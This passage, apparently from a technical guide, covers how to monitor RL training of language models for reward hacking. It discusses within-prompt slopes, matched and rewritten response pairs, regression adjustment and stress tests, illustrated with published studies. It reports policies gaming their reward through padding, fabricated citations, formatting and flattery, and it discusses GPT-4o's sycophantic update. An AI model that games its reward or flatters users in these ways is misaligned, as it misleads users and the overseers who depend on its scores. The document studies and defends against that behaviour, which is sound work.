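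### Why the prompt mix has to stay fixed

Centring removes differences between prompts in average answer quality, but not in slope. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the public PRISM dataset to measure how much the slope can differ. Each participant typed an opening prompt, up to four language models answered it, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people.

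Their regression is similar to the one above. It has a separate intercept for each conversation, twelve text features, and terms for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. It clusters standard errors by participant because each person rated several conversations. With the other features held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists and headings got 1.93 more.

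The weight on length depended on the request. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of extra prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, a difference equal to 30% of the average weight. If a team's monitoring prompts shifted during a run from mostly long questions about contested issues to mostly short factual ones, the gold slope for length would fall even if the policy had not changed. A shift in the opposite direction could hide a real decline.

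Teams often change the training prompts during a run, for instance by moving to harder problems. They can then keep measuring on the original monitoring set and start a second series for the new prompts. Replacing the original set would break the series at the point where the policy's training changed.

Chen and colleagues also found that length mattered less when participants compared two answers from the same model, as they did in later turns, where the weight was 1.84 points. Other differences between opening and later turns may have contributed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a slope estimated across several models will hold within one checkpoint. The ratings also show what people rewarded, which could include length for its own sake. A gold judgment from similar raters would have the same problem.

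### Same-prompt comparisons in real runs

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give the closest published example of the procedure. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against proxy reward models built on each of the two families, with three random seeds for each of the four pairings. Every 10 steps, each policy answered the same 500 prompts. They used the average of two larger reward models as the gold judgment. To study length, they compared responses across the three seeds for the same prompt at the same step.

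Here, *rent* means proxy reward in excess of gold reward, so the slope of rent on length is the proxy slope minus the gold slope. Multiplying that slope by the growth in length gives the part of the increase in rent that is associated with length. This part was between 14% and 30% of the increase, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. It was largest for Qwen policies trained against a Llama proxy, whose answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

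Gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies, though by less than the proxy reward implied, and fell with length for the Llama policies. Only the Llama policies had therefore decoupled by the definition used here. Wang, Du and colleagues conjecture that the Llama policies pad their answers while the Qwen policies elaborate. They describe the estimate as correlational and note that it overlaps with formatting. Because the three seeds are three different policies, the one that writes the longest answers may also differ from the others in more than length.

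Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tracked how well the whole proxy reward, rather than a single feature, correlated with gold judgments within each prompt during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. The policy's own base model graded the responses during training, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert. For each of 50 or 60 prompts, they correlated the advantages the two graders would assign to 16 responses, then averaged the correlations across prompts.

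This correlation helped the researchers choose which version of the proxy to train against, because proxies with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better stories. But it did not predict how long the improvement would last. After the story-writing policy exploited one grading rubric, the researchers wrote a new one from fresh expert feedback, and the policy quickly over-optimised against it even though the correlation was still reasonable. When they trained a proxy on the expert's scores without the written reasoning, the correlation fell rapidly.

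This fits the covariance identity, which covers only the next small update. Ye and Benton decided when to stop by collecting about 100 new expert grades at regular intervals, not by using the correlation. They updated the proxy if the mean had fallen by a standard deviation or more.

### A correlation that was near zero throughout

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk deliberately rewarded a policy only for surface features. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, with a reward that added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. They logged correctness separately as a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

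Over 476 training steps, the policy learned to produce more of what the reward favored. On 320 held-out questions, citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and length from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Nearly all of this drop came from responses with no answer in the required format, as the share of responses with a correctly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

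The researchers also computed a rolling correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a window of 128 responses. It stayed near zero for the whole run, often dipped below it, and ended at −0.020. They take this to mean that the proxy was decoupled from the true reward, and say that a healthy reward would have a correlation near 1.

A correlation that never rises is poor evidence of decoupling. The reward included no measure of correctness. Sahoo and Shenk built a score from the same three features, and it depended almost entirely on length. On a set of 84 questions, this score was already slightly negatively related to correctness before training. It therefore seems more likely that the proxy was never coupled to quality than that it decoupled during training. Under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, it would not count as a proxy. The run shows that optimising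 surface features can ruin a policy, but it contains no decoupling for a monitor to detect.

Such a moment would also have been hard to detect with this statistic. Each update used eight responses to each of four prompts, so a window of 128 responses covers 16 prompts and four successive versions of the policy. The correlation therefore mixes associations that arise from differences between easy and hard prompts, between earlier and later policies, and between one policy's responses to the same prompt. Only the last is the within-prompt association. Even if all 128 responses were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.09, so −0.020 is indistinguishable from zero. Sahoo and Shenk do not interpret it as a negative correlation either.

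The scoring of the true reward adds to the problem. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% were wrong, giving a mean true reward of about +0.10. After training, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, giving a mean of about +0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the mean true reward fell by less than 0.07, because the policy had been guessing only slightly better than chance, and guessing at chance scores the same on average as not answering.

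Correlations are affected in the same way. Suppose half the responses run too long and never reach the answer line, while the other half give an answer that is right 55.6% of the time, the rate before training. The correlation between running too long and the true reward is then only −0.08. If the true reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the correlation would be −0.62. Range restriction also affects the correlation late in the run. If 10.9% of the 128 responses in a window contain an answer, only about 14 have a nonzero true reward, and the correlation depends on those few.

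The existing data might be enough for a better analysis, since every training step produced eight responses to the same question and the correct answers were known. Regressing correctness on each feature within each group of eight would show whether longer or more heavily cited responses were ever more likely to be right, and when that association weakened.

The cause of the collapse is also uncertain, because training and evaluation both cut responses off at 256 tokens. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold, and the model was instructed to put its answer last. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training. The policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of tokens before reaching one. Of the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, 65.7% were right, which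 suggests the policy could still do the task, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%. On the 84-question set, only one of five such answers was right. Sahoo and Shenk point out that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations. They trained with a single seed.

Their other monitor, the *Regret Gap*, subtracts a rescaled gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward. It sets the scale from the first tenth of training, roughly the first 48 steps, assuming that the two rewards still move together then. On the 84-question set, accuracy had already dropped from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45, so the calibration period probably included part of the failure.

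### A sliding-window alarm

In the first version of *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), the detector computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over the last 50 timesteps. It learns an expected correlation from early training and raises an alarm when the current correlation is more than 0.5 below it.

The researchers tested the detector on Atari games, simulated robots, grid navigation and three environments they built to invite reward hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. For the category the detector targets, about four in five alarms were correct (precision 0.789), and it caught about five in six cases (recall 0.834). The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold by cross-validation on the same labelled episodes, so the detector could perform worse on a new kind of task. Varying the threshold between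 0.3 and 0.7 changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.05.

None of these tasks involved a language model. In a game, the true objective can be measured at every timestep with almost no effort, but in a chat run, each of the 50 values would need a gold judgment. Consecutive timesteps in a game also come from one continuous attempt, whereas 50 consecutive responses from a language model might answer 50 different questions, which would introduce all the problems of pooling.

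The threshold may also be too high. In the earlier example of a feature with a slope of 0.5, the correlation with gold quality was 0.45 at the start of the run. A drop of more than 0.5 would take it below −0.05, so the correlation could fall to zero without triggering the detector. Because the detector measures the drop from the initial level, it probably would not have triggered at any point in the legal-reasoning run, where the correlation began near zero.

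### Runs where only the averages were tracked

Most accounts of failed runs report only averages for the reward and some measure of quality, not slopes, but averages can still show that the two diverged. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy trains against a judge model of the same size that reasons before it grades. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the training judge would prefer the later policy in about 72% of comparisons and the gold judge in about 15%. The two sets of ratings were fitted separately, so the difference between them is meaningless. The paper also cautions that the divergence does not identify a mechanism or establish that people would see a decline in quality.

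The field guide *What Broke & Why* describes a case with more detail about the features. Verma trained an agent to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward combined a correctness score, a bonus for *grounding* (the overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages), and penalties for excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. The agent received the grounding bonus whether or not its answer was right.

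At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on an average of 26.8% of held-out questions, and both the training score and grounding were improving. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run degenerated into overlong, truncated output. Verma's narrative places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but his timeline shows that accuracy had dropped by step 1,000. The decline could have begun at any point after step 500, so anyone relying on these checkpoints could have detected it up to 500 steps late.

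Grounding rose with accuracy early on and was high after accuracy fell, which suggests that the two decoupled, but their averages alone can't establish this. For any given question, better-grounded answers may still have been correct more often at step 1,000, and accuracy may have fallen because the agent was making only about one search per question. Distinguishing these possibilities would take several answers to each question, each scored for grounding and correctness. Correctness is easy to check in this setting, so most of the work would have been generating the answers.

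Nobody was scoring sycophancy as a feature when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

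Before release, the model's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not specifically testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model. The company had research projects on related problems, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

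This account offers two lessons for monitoring, the first about the gold judgment. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was both a metric in the A/B test and part of the new reward, so behaviour that the reward had encouraged was likely to score well on that metric. The testers' impressions were more independent, but they were informal, and OpenAI had no agreed way of weighing them against favourable numbers.

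The procedure works only for features that someone has thought to score. A team can reduce this problem by storing the monitoring responses from every checkpoint. If a tester later notices flattery, the team can use a classifier to score the stored responses for it, then work out when flattery increased and whether it ever correlated with better answers. OpenAI does not report such an analysis, so the published account does not show whether agreeableness correlated with quality earlier in training.

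### What observation alone cannot establish

Even a perfectly estimated within-prompt slope only describes how responses happened to differ, so it does not show what would happen if someone made a given response longer or shorter.

When a policy's longer answers to maths problems are worse, the extra length may be padding that hides the solution, or it may come from attempts to recover from an early mistake. In both cases, the slope of quality on length is negative. Trimming would help the padded answers but would remove the attempts at correction from the others. Covariates could separate the two cases only if the team had scored the responses for signs of backtracking.

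The opposite error is also possible. A policy might write its longest answers when it happens to recall the most relevant facts. Longer answers would then be better, and the slope would be positive, even though the extra words added nothing beyond those facts. If training then made every answer longer, the policy would have to fill the space with something else. The gold slope would have given no warning of this before the policy changed.

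Intervening on a training run can rule out some explanations. Verma suspected that truncation was causing the search agent's collapse, so he doubled the maximum length, but the collapse returned at step 1,416. He then changed the reward so that the bonus and penalties counted only to the extent that the answer was correct, and he reports that the reward hacking stopped. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than the original curves, but it required more training runs. It also tested the reward as a whole, so it does not show whether grounding helped or hurt any particular answer.

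## Comparing responses matched on the feature or rewritten to change it

To learn whether a feature helps a particular answer, a team can compare that answer with another response to the same prompt. The second response can match the answer on the feature and differ in other ways, or it can differ only in the feature.

A *feature-matched pair* is two responses with equal or nearly equal amounts of the feature. If the proxy ranks one higher, the feature can't be the reason, and a gold judgment shows whether that response is better. A *rewritten pair* is a response and an edited copy that differs, as far as possible, only in the feature. A gold judgment of that pair shows whether more of the feature improves the answer.

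The covariance between gold quality and proxy reward has two parts, one that runs through the feature and a remainder. Comparing responses matched on the feature tests the remainder, because the feature's contribution to the reward cancels. Comparing a response with a version rewritten to change the feature tests the gold slope, which is how much gold quality changes with the feature.

| With the feature equal, the proxy's favourite wins on gold | With content equal, more of the feature wins on gold | Likely situation |
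| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half the time | More than half the time | The feature still helps, and the proxy also picks up other kinds of quality |
| More than half the time | Half the time or less | The feature has decoupled, but the rest of the reward is useful |
| About half the time | More than half the time | The proxy adds little beyond the feature, which still helps |
| About half the time | Half the time or less | The reward no longer tracks quality by either route |

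Rewritten pairs can show that a feature has decoupled, provided the proxy still prefers the version with more of it. Feature-matched pairs help the team decide what to do next. A penalty on the feature may be enough if the rest of the reward is useful, but otherwise the team probably needs a new reward.

### Matching on the feature

At a single checkpoint, the matched comparison works as follows.

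1. Sample several responses to each monitoring prompt.
2. List the pairs of responses to the same prompt whose amounts of the feature differ by no more than a set tolerance.
3. Score both responses with the proxy and mark the one with the higher score.
4. Ask a gold judge, who doesn't know the scores, which response is better.
5. Record how often the marked response wins, counting a tie as half a win.

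The team then repeats this comparison at later checkpoints with the same prompts, tolerance and judge. If the win rate falls towards 50%, the proxy is getting worse at detecting quality other than the feature. The team can also pair a late-checkpoint response with an early one to test whether training has improved the answers in any way other than through the feature.

*Binning* is the simplest way to make such a comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a team sorts responses into short and long. Before training, 80% are short, with a mean reward of 0.20 for short responses and 0.80 for long ones. After training, 20% are short, and the means are 0.25 and 0.85. The overall mean reward has risen from 0.32 to 0.73, a gain of 0.41, but the mean within each bin has risen by only 0.05. So about 12% of the gain comes from higher reward at a given length, and the rest comes from writing more long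 responses.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Llama-7B policies they had trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), RLCD (dialogues) and Stack (technical questions). They grouped responses by length into 20-token bins, measured the change in mean reward within each bin, and averaged the changes, giving more weight to bins with more responses.

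| Dataset | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain within length bins | Share of gain within bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

By this measure, longer answers explain 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more.

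The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because few bins contained responses from both before and after training, as the policy's answers had more than doubled in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained policies with a stronger KL penalty. On WebGPT, this kept the mean length to 120 tokens, and the share within bins rose to 15.1%, which is still small.

They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. On WebGPT, AI annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. Any preference the annotators had for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer text than the length-only reward did but won only 48% of the time.

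These models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The binning also covered only the proxy reward, so it shows that the reward grew mostly through length but not whether the extra length made the answers better. Testing that would require gold judgments within and across the bins.

### How close a match has to be

Bins and tolerances both leave some difference in the feature, and even a small difference can matter a great deal. For example, in a pre-registered experiment on citations, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) collected answers to 900 questions from twelve checkpoints at various stages of training, including base models trained only to predict text. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. Naboulsi then fitted a simple preference model to four surface features: the number of citations, whether they were properly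 formatted, and how plausible the author names and the venues looked. The preference model had no information about whether the cited works existed.

Naboulsi fitted the preference model to answers from the Tülu 3 family and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from the OLMo 2 family, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final, post-trained model. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 85.78% of pairs. Among the 2,283 pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one, Naboulsi's preregistered control, the figure was 78.76%. Among the 904 pairs with identical counts, it was 51.55%.

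The published figures are enough to separate pairs that differ by exactly one citation from pairs with equal counts. Without that separation, the drop from 85.78% to 78.76% looks like a modest weakening of the preference.

| Difference in number of citations | Pairs | Preference for the post-trained answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 904 | 52% |
| Exactly one | 1,379 | 97% |
| Two or more | 1,317 | 98% |

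One extra citation had almost the same effect as several. Matching responses to within one citation lowered the overall figure only because pairs with equal counts made up a larger share of the sample. As Naboulsi points out, the base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the final model 1.31, so this matching still includes pairs with no citation in one response and one in the other, the most common contrast in the data.

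A team can catch this problem with a balance check, which tests whether the response that the proxy ranks higher still tends to have more of the feature after matching. If it does, the tolerance is too wide, even if it seems small.

The pairs with identical citation counts have a different weakness: most contain no citations. Only 5.3% of the base model's answers contained any, so at least 700 or so of the 904 pairs must have had none in either answer, which left the preference model no citation features to compare. It scored 856 pairs as ties. Naboulsi concludes that the preference for post-trained answers is almost entirely a preference for more citations, and that plausible-looking citations add close to nothing. The evidence for the role of quantity is strong. But in the 48 pairs that the model could decide, it chose the post-trained answer 38 times (79%) and the base answer 10 times.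 The appearance of citations may therefore matter when both answers have them, though the study has too few such pairs to estimate how much.

Naboulsi added the analysis of identical counts after seeing that the registered control was too loose, and labels it as a later addition. All of these percentages describe a proxy's preference. Naboulsi checked separately whether the citations were real but didn't use those checks to judge the matched pairs, so the result shows what the proxy rewards but not whether the response it preferred was better.

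### What exact matching does to the sample

Exact matching reduced Naboulsi's sample by three-quarters, and the remaining pairs were atypical because most came from cases in which the post-trained model cited nothing. One of the four prompts told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Across all twelve checkpoints, 32% of answers to that prompt contained a citation, compared with 67% to 70% for the other three. The matched sample therefore probably overrepresents that prompt, which discouraged citation, the behaviour under study.

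Features with many possible values are harder to match. Suppose the lengths of a policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 tokens. Two random responses will be within 20 tokens of each other about 6% of the time, so eight responses, which form 28 pairs, will yield one or two matches on average. If a late checkpoint's responses are 800 tokens longer on average than an early checkpoint's, only about one early-late pair in a thousand will match.

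The few matches would also be poor evidence about typical answers from either checkpoint. They would pair some of the early policy's longest answers with some of the late policy's shortest, and those short answers may be refusals or answers to unusually easy readings of the question.

The set of prompts that yield matches can also change during a run, which can shift the win rate even if the proxy's accuracy on each prompt stays the same. It is safer to report how many prompts and pairs remain after matching at each checkpoint, and to weight the results so that each type of prompt counts equally throughout.

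A team can sometimes avoid discarding responses by prompting for matched ones. One of Naboulsi's prompts requested at least two citations, and another requested a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. For post-trained checkpoints, the estimated probability of at least one fabricated citation was 74% with the first prompt and 45% with the second. The gap was 28 percentage points, or 13 under the citation-checking procedure that Naboulsi originally registered. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the fabrication. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that training rewards caused it, because the study changed prompts and not rewards, and ordinary instruction-following could have the same effect.

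### Regression adjustment

Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates what would happen at equal amounts of the feature. The best-known example is the length-controlled AlpacaEval score. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's answers to 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge's verdicts with a formula of this form:

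P(model's answer wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / SD) + instruction term)

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. The model term measures the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline. SD is the standard deviation of the length difference. Tanh flattens for large values, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

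They tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or detailed. The baseline's uncorrected score against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. With length control, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers still scored below 50%, and it is hard to say whether this was because the adjustment was incomplete or because they left out something useful.

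A similar regression can answer the matched question within one checkpoint. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

log-odds(A wins on gold) = λ × (reward of A − reward of B) + φ × (feature of A − feature of B)

If λ is positive, the proxy reward predicts gold quality even between answers with the same amount of the feature. If φ is negative, the answer with more of the feature tends to be worse when two answers have the same reward, so the proxy overvalues the feature. The proxy can overvalue a feature that still helps, so a negative φ does not by itself show decoupling. The within-prompt regression on gold judgments gives a better estimate of the gold slope because it leaves the reward out.

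Regression also needs some long and some short responses from each policy, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, and describes a trained model whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters. For a model like that, the score at equal length may be an extrapolation to answers the model hardly ever writes. A matched comparison would make the problem obvious, because it would run out of pairs. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap. The same caution applies to the fall in the smaller Qwen3 chat model's length-controlled win rate, since its answers had doubled in length.

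The length adjustment can also fail if a developer cuts answers short whenever the model is doing badly. Short answers would then nearly always lose, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and the adjustment would remove them from the score. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising large values of φ. A training run could produce the same pattern without anyone trying to cheat, for instance if a policy started giving one-line refusals to hard questions.

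Finally, a score at equal length excludes any effect of length, including the benefit of steps that shorter answers omit. To find out whether the extra length helps, researchers have to change an answer's length and judge the result.

### Rewriting to change the feature

At a single checkpoint, the rewritten comparison works as follows.

1. Sample responses from the checkpoint.
2. Have an editor model add more of the feature to some responses and remove it from others, with instructions to keep the claims, the reasoning and even the mistakes.
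3. Check that the feature changed and the claims did not, and record how many edits fail.
4. Score both versions with the proxy, and have a gold judge compare them in random order.
5. Record how often the proxy prefers the version with more of the feature, and how often the gold judge does.

Across checkpoints, the sign of decoupling is a gold preference rate that falls to 50% or below while the proxy's rate stays above 50%.

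Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o write the responses, and created a version with more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority human preference with the preferences of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

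The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The reward models disagreed with it on more than 50% of pairs for vagueness and jargon, and on about 15% for list formatting. Across the five features, the amount of the feature had a mean correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

The proxy's preference alone is not enough to identify a problem, as list formatting shows. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, the strongest preference reported for any feature, but people mostly agreed with them, so lists seem to have still correlated with quality on those questions. By contrast, commercial judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

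Comparing the model's preference rate with people's is a better way to detect decoupling than measuring how often they disagree, because the disagreement rate is harder to interpret. If people are split evenly and their votes are unrelated to the model's choices, the model will disagree with them half the time whether it prefers the feature in 50% of pairs or in 90%. Reward models and people preferred sycophantic answers at similar overall rates but disagreed on about 40% of individual pairs, probably partly because of noise in the votes.

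Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the rewritten pairs with 2,500 ordinary pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in an ordinary pair contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time, a slight preference. When rewriting isolated the feature, the correlation with human preference was lower for jargon and higher for list formatting. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable to the people judging it. Alternatively, responses with jargon in the ordinary data may have had other merits, a confound that rewriting should remove. The questions in the two datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

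### When a rewrite changes more than the feature

The main objection to rewritten pairs is that an editor rarely changes only one thing. In one sample pair from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the "longer" version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. A judge who preferred it might be responding to the added information rather than the length.

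Some of these side effects are systematic. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a response, whatever the instruction. A team that compares the original with the rewrite therefore measures the effect of the feature plus the effect of the corrections.

This bias is particularly dangerous for a monitor because it can change during a run. Suppose that bullet points raise gold quality by 0.1 throughout and that the editor's tidying raises it by 0.3. When the original has no bullet points, the edited copy gains both amounts, so bullet points appear to be worth +0.4. When the original has bullet points, the edited copy loses 0.1 and gains 0.3, so they appear to be worth −0.2. If 20% of answers have bullet points at the first checkpoint and 80% do at a later one, the average estimate falls from +0.28 to −0.08, and the team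 would report decoupling even though the value of bullet points never changed.

Reber and colleagues propose rewriting each response twice. The editor removes the bullet points and then puts them back. The team compares the two edited versions and leaves out the original. Both versions have had the typos corrected, so the effect of the corrections cancels. In the example, the estimate is +0.1 at both checkpoints. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to make their pairs.

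Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on whether the editor is adding or removing the feature, and they must contribute to the score separately from the feature, so that tidying an answer changes its score by the same amount whether or not it has bullet points. They present these assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and don't claim that every editor meets them. They developed the method for reward models, but the same argument applies if gold judgments replace the rewards.

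The assumption about direction is likely to fail for length, because an editor has to invent material to lengthen an answer but choose what to cut to shorten it. Self-praise is easier, since the editor can usually add or delete a sentence without touching the rest. Rewriting twice means neither version is in the policy's own words, and both need new gold judgments even if the team already has one for the original.

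*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard. It proposes an explanation of why a reward model preferred one response to another, such as a friendlier tone. An editor then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it. If the editor improved every response it changed, the explanation would tend to pass the addition test and fail the removal test.

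To limit side effects, a language model first finds the words in each response that show the behaviour, and the editor changes the text around them. Even so, after He and colleagues trained their explanation models on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions. An edit with no real effect would move the reward in the expected direction half the time by chance, and two independent edits would both do so a quarter of the time. A pass on one pair is weak evidence, so it is better to look at the average size of the change over many pairs.

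Averaging the effects of adding and removing a feature on gold judgments can also hide whether a response already has the right amount of it. In the earlier example, quality depends on length as 0.40F − 0.04F², with F in hundreds of tokens. Adding 100 tokens to a 500-token answer lowers its quality by 0.04, and so does removing 100. Averaged together, the two edits imply that length has no effect, but separately they show that the answer is already the right length. If the policy had instead filled the answer with harmless padding, the gold slope would still be zero, but removing 100 tokens would not lower the quality.

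### Stress tests during training

Rewriting can also provide a warning before anyone pays for gold judgments. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes making controlled changes to outputs to separate a scorer's sensitivity to exploitable features, such as formatting, from improvements in content. The paper is a retitled January 2026 revision of the one that introduced the sliding-window alarm.

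To apply the idea to formatting, a team could score the responses at each checkpoint as written, again after converting lists and headings to plain paragraphs, and again after deleting key facts but keeping the original layout.

| Version of the responses | Mean reward at step 0 | Mean reward at step 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Formatting removed | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Key facts removed | 0.2 | 1.3 |

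At step 0, removing the formatting lowers the reward by 0.1 and removing the facts lowers it by 0.8. By step 300, the drops are 0.7 and 0.5. The reward has risen by 0.8 over those steps, but the reward with formatting removed has risen by only 0.2, so three-quarters of the gain depends on formatting. The scorer has not changed, but the policy now produces more responses whose scores depend heavily on formatting.

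These measurements require only an editor to rewrite responses and the proxy to score them, so a team could run them often. But they measure only what the proxy responds to, and formatting may help readers too, as it apparently did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. If the proxy becomes more sensitive to formatting, that is a reason to collect gold judgments of the rewritten pairs to determine whether formatting has decoupled from quality.

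The revised paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test on reinforcement-learning tasks. In the first version, Shihab and colleagues reported the same figures for a combination of six detectors, which looked for things like unusual reward patterns, impossible scores and strange sequences of actions. None of the six perturbed the outputs. It is therefore unclear what the figures measure, and they are not good evidence that perturbation in particular detects exploitation.

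The gold judge needs testing as well. *RubricRobustness* describes a tool that takes answers an AI grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. A gold judge should lower its score when a statement becomes false and should not raise it for padding. If it fails these tests, its verdicts on rewritten pairs may share the proxy's biases.

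### Rebuilding the pairs at each checkpoint

Even a good set of rewritten pairs can't detect decoupling if it is made before training and reused throughout. If the texts, the proxy and the gold judge all stay the same, the results will also stay the same apart from noise, however the policy changes.

How much a feature helps depends on the answer it appears in. Under the same quality formula, pairs made from the starting policy's 300-token answers would still show a benefit from extra length long after the policy had begun writing 700-token answers, which extra length makes worse. The policy may also learn a different form of the feature from the one an editor would add. For example, it might pad answers with a paragraph restating the question, where an editor might add a few adjectives. Late in a run, removing the feature from the policy's own text is therefore usually more informative than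 adding it, because removal tests the form that training produced.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, trained a reward model with less weight on examples where its preference changed after edits to surface features. When they measured this sensitivity only once, before training, the finished model scored 66.4 on a benchmark, compared with 69.0 without any correction. When they kept updating the measurements during training, it scored 73.1. They edited the texts only once and rescored them as the reward model changed, so this result supports refreshing the measurements rather than the pairs. In policy training, the scorer is usually fixed and the responses change, so a team has to refresh the responses.

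The prompts, the editor model and its instructions should stay the same, or a change in the editing could look like a change in the policy. A small frozen set of pairs is still useful as a control. If the gold judge's preferences on those pairs shift during the run, the judge has changed, and the team should not attribute a similar shift on the fresh pairs to the policy.

Edits may also get harder as training continues. Removing one compliment from an early answer is easy, but a late answer may have flattery in every paragraph, and removing it all could mean rewriting the whole text. More edits will then fail the check in step 3, and the surviving pairs will come mainly from the answers where the policy exploited the feature least. The team should therefore report the failure rate beside the two preference rates at every checkpoint.

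## Training runs with planted biases or a known gold score

In an ordinary training run, no one knows when the policy began to exploit the scorer, so no one can say whether a monitor's alarm was early, late or false. Researchers therefore test detection methods on runs where they can tell when exploitation began. Some treat the scores of a large reward model as the truth. Others add a known flaw to the scorer and count how often the policy exploits it.

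### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the first approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the gold reward during optimisation.

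Gold reward rose, peaked and fell, and this curve fitted it well:

gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

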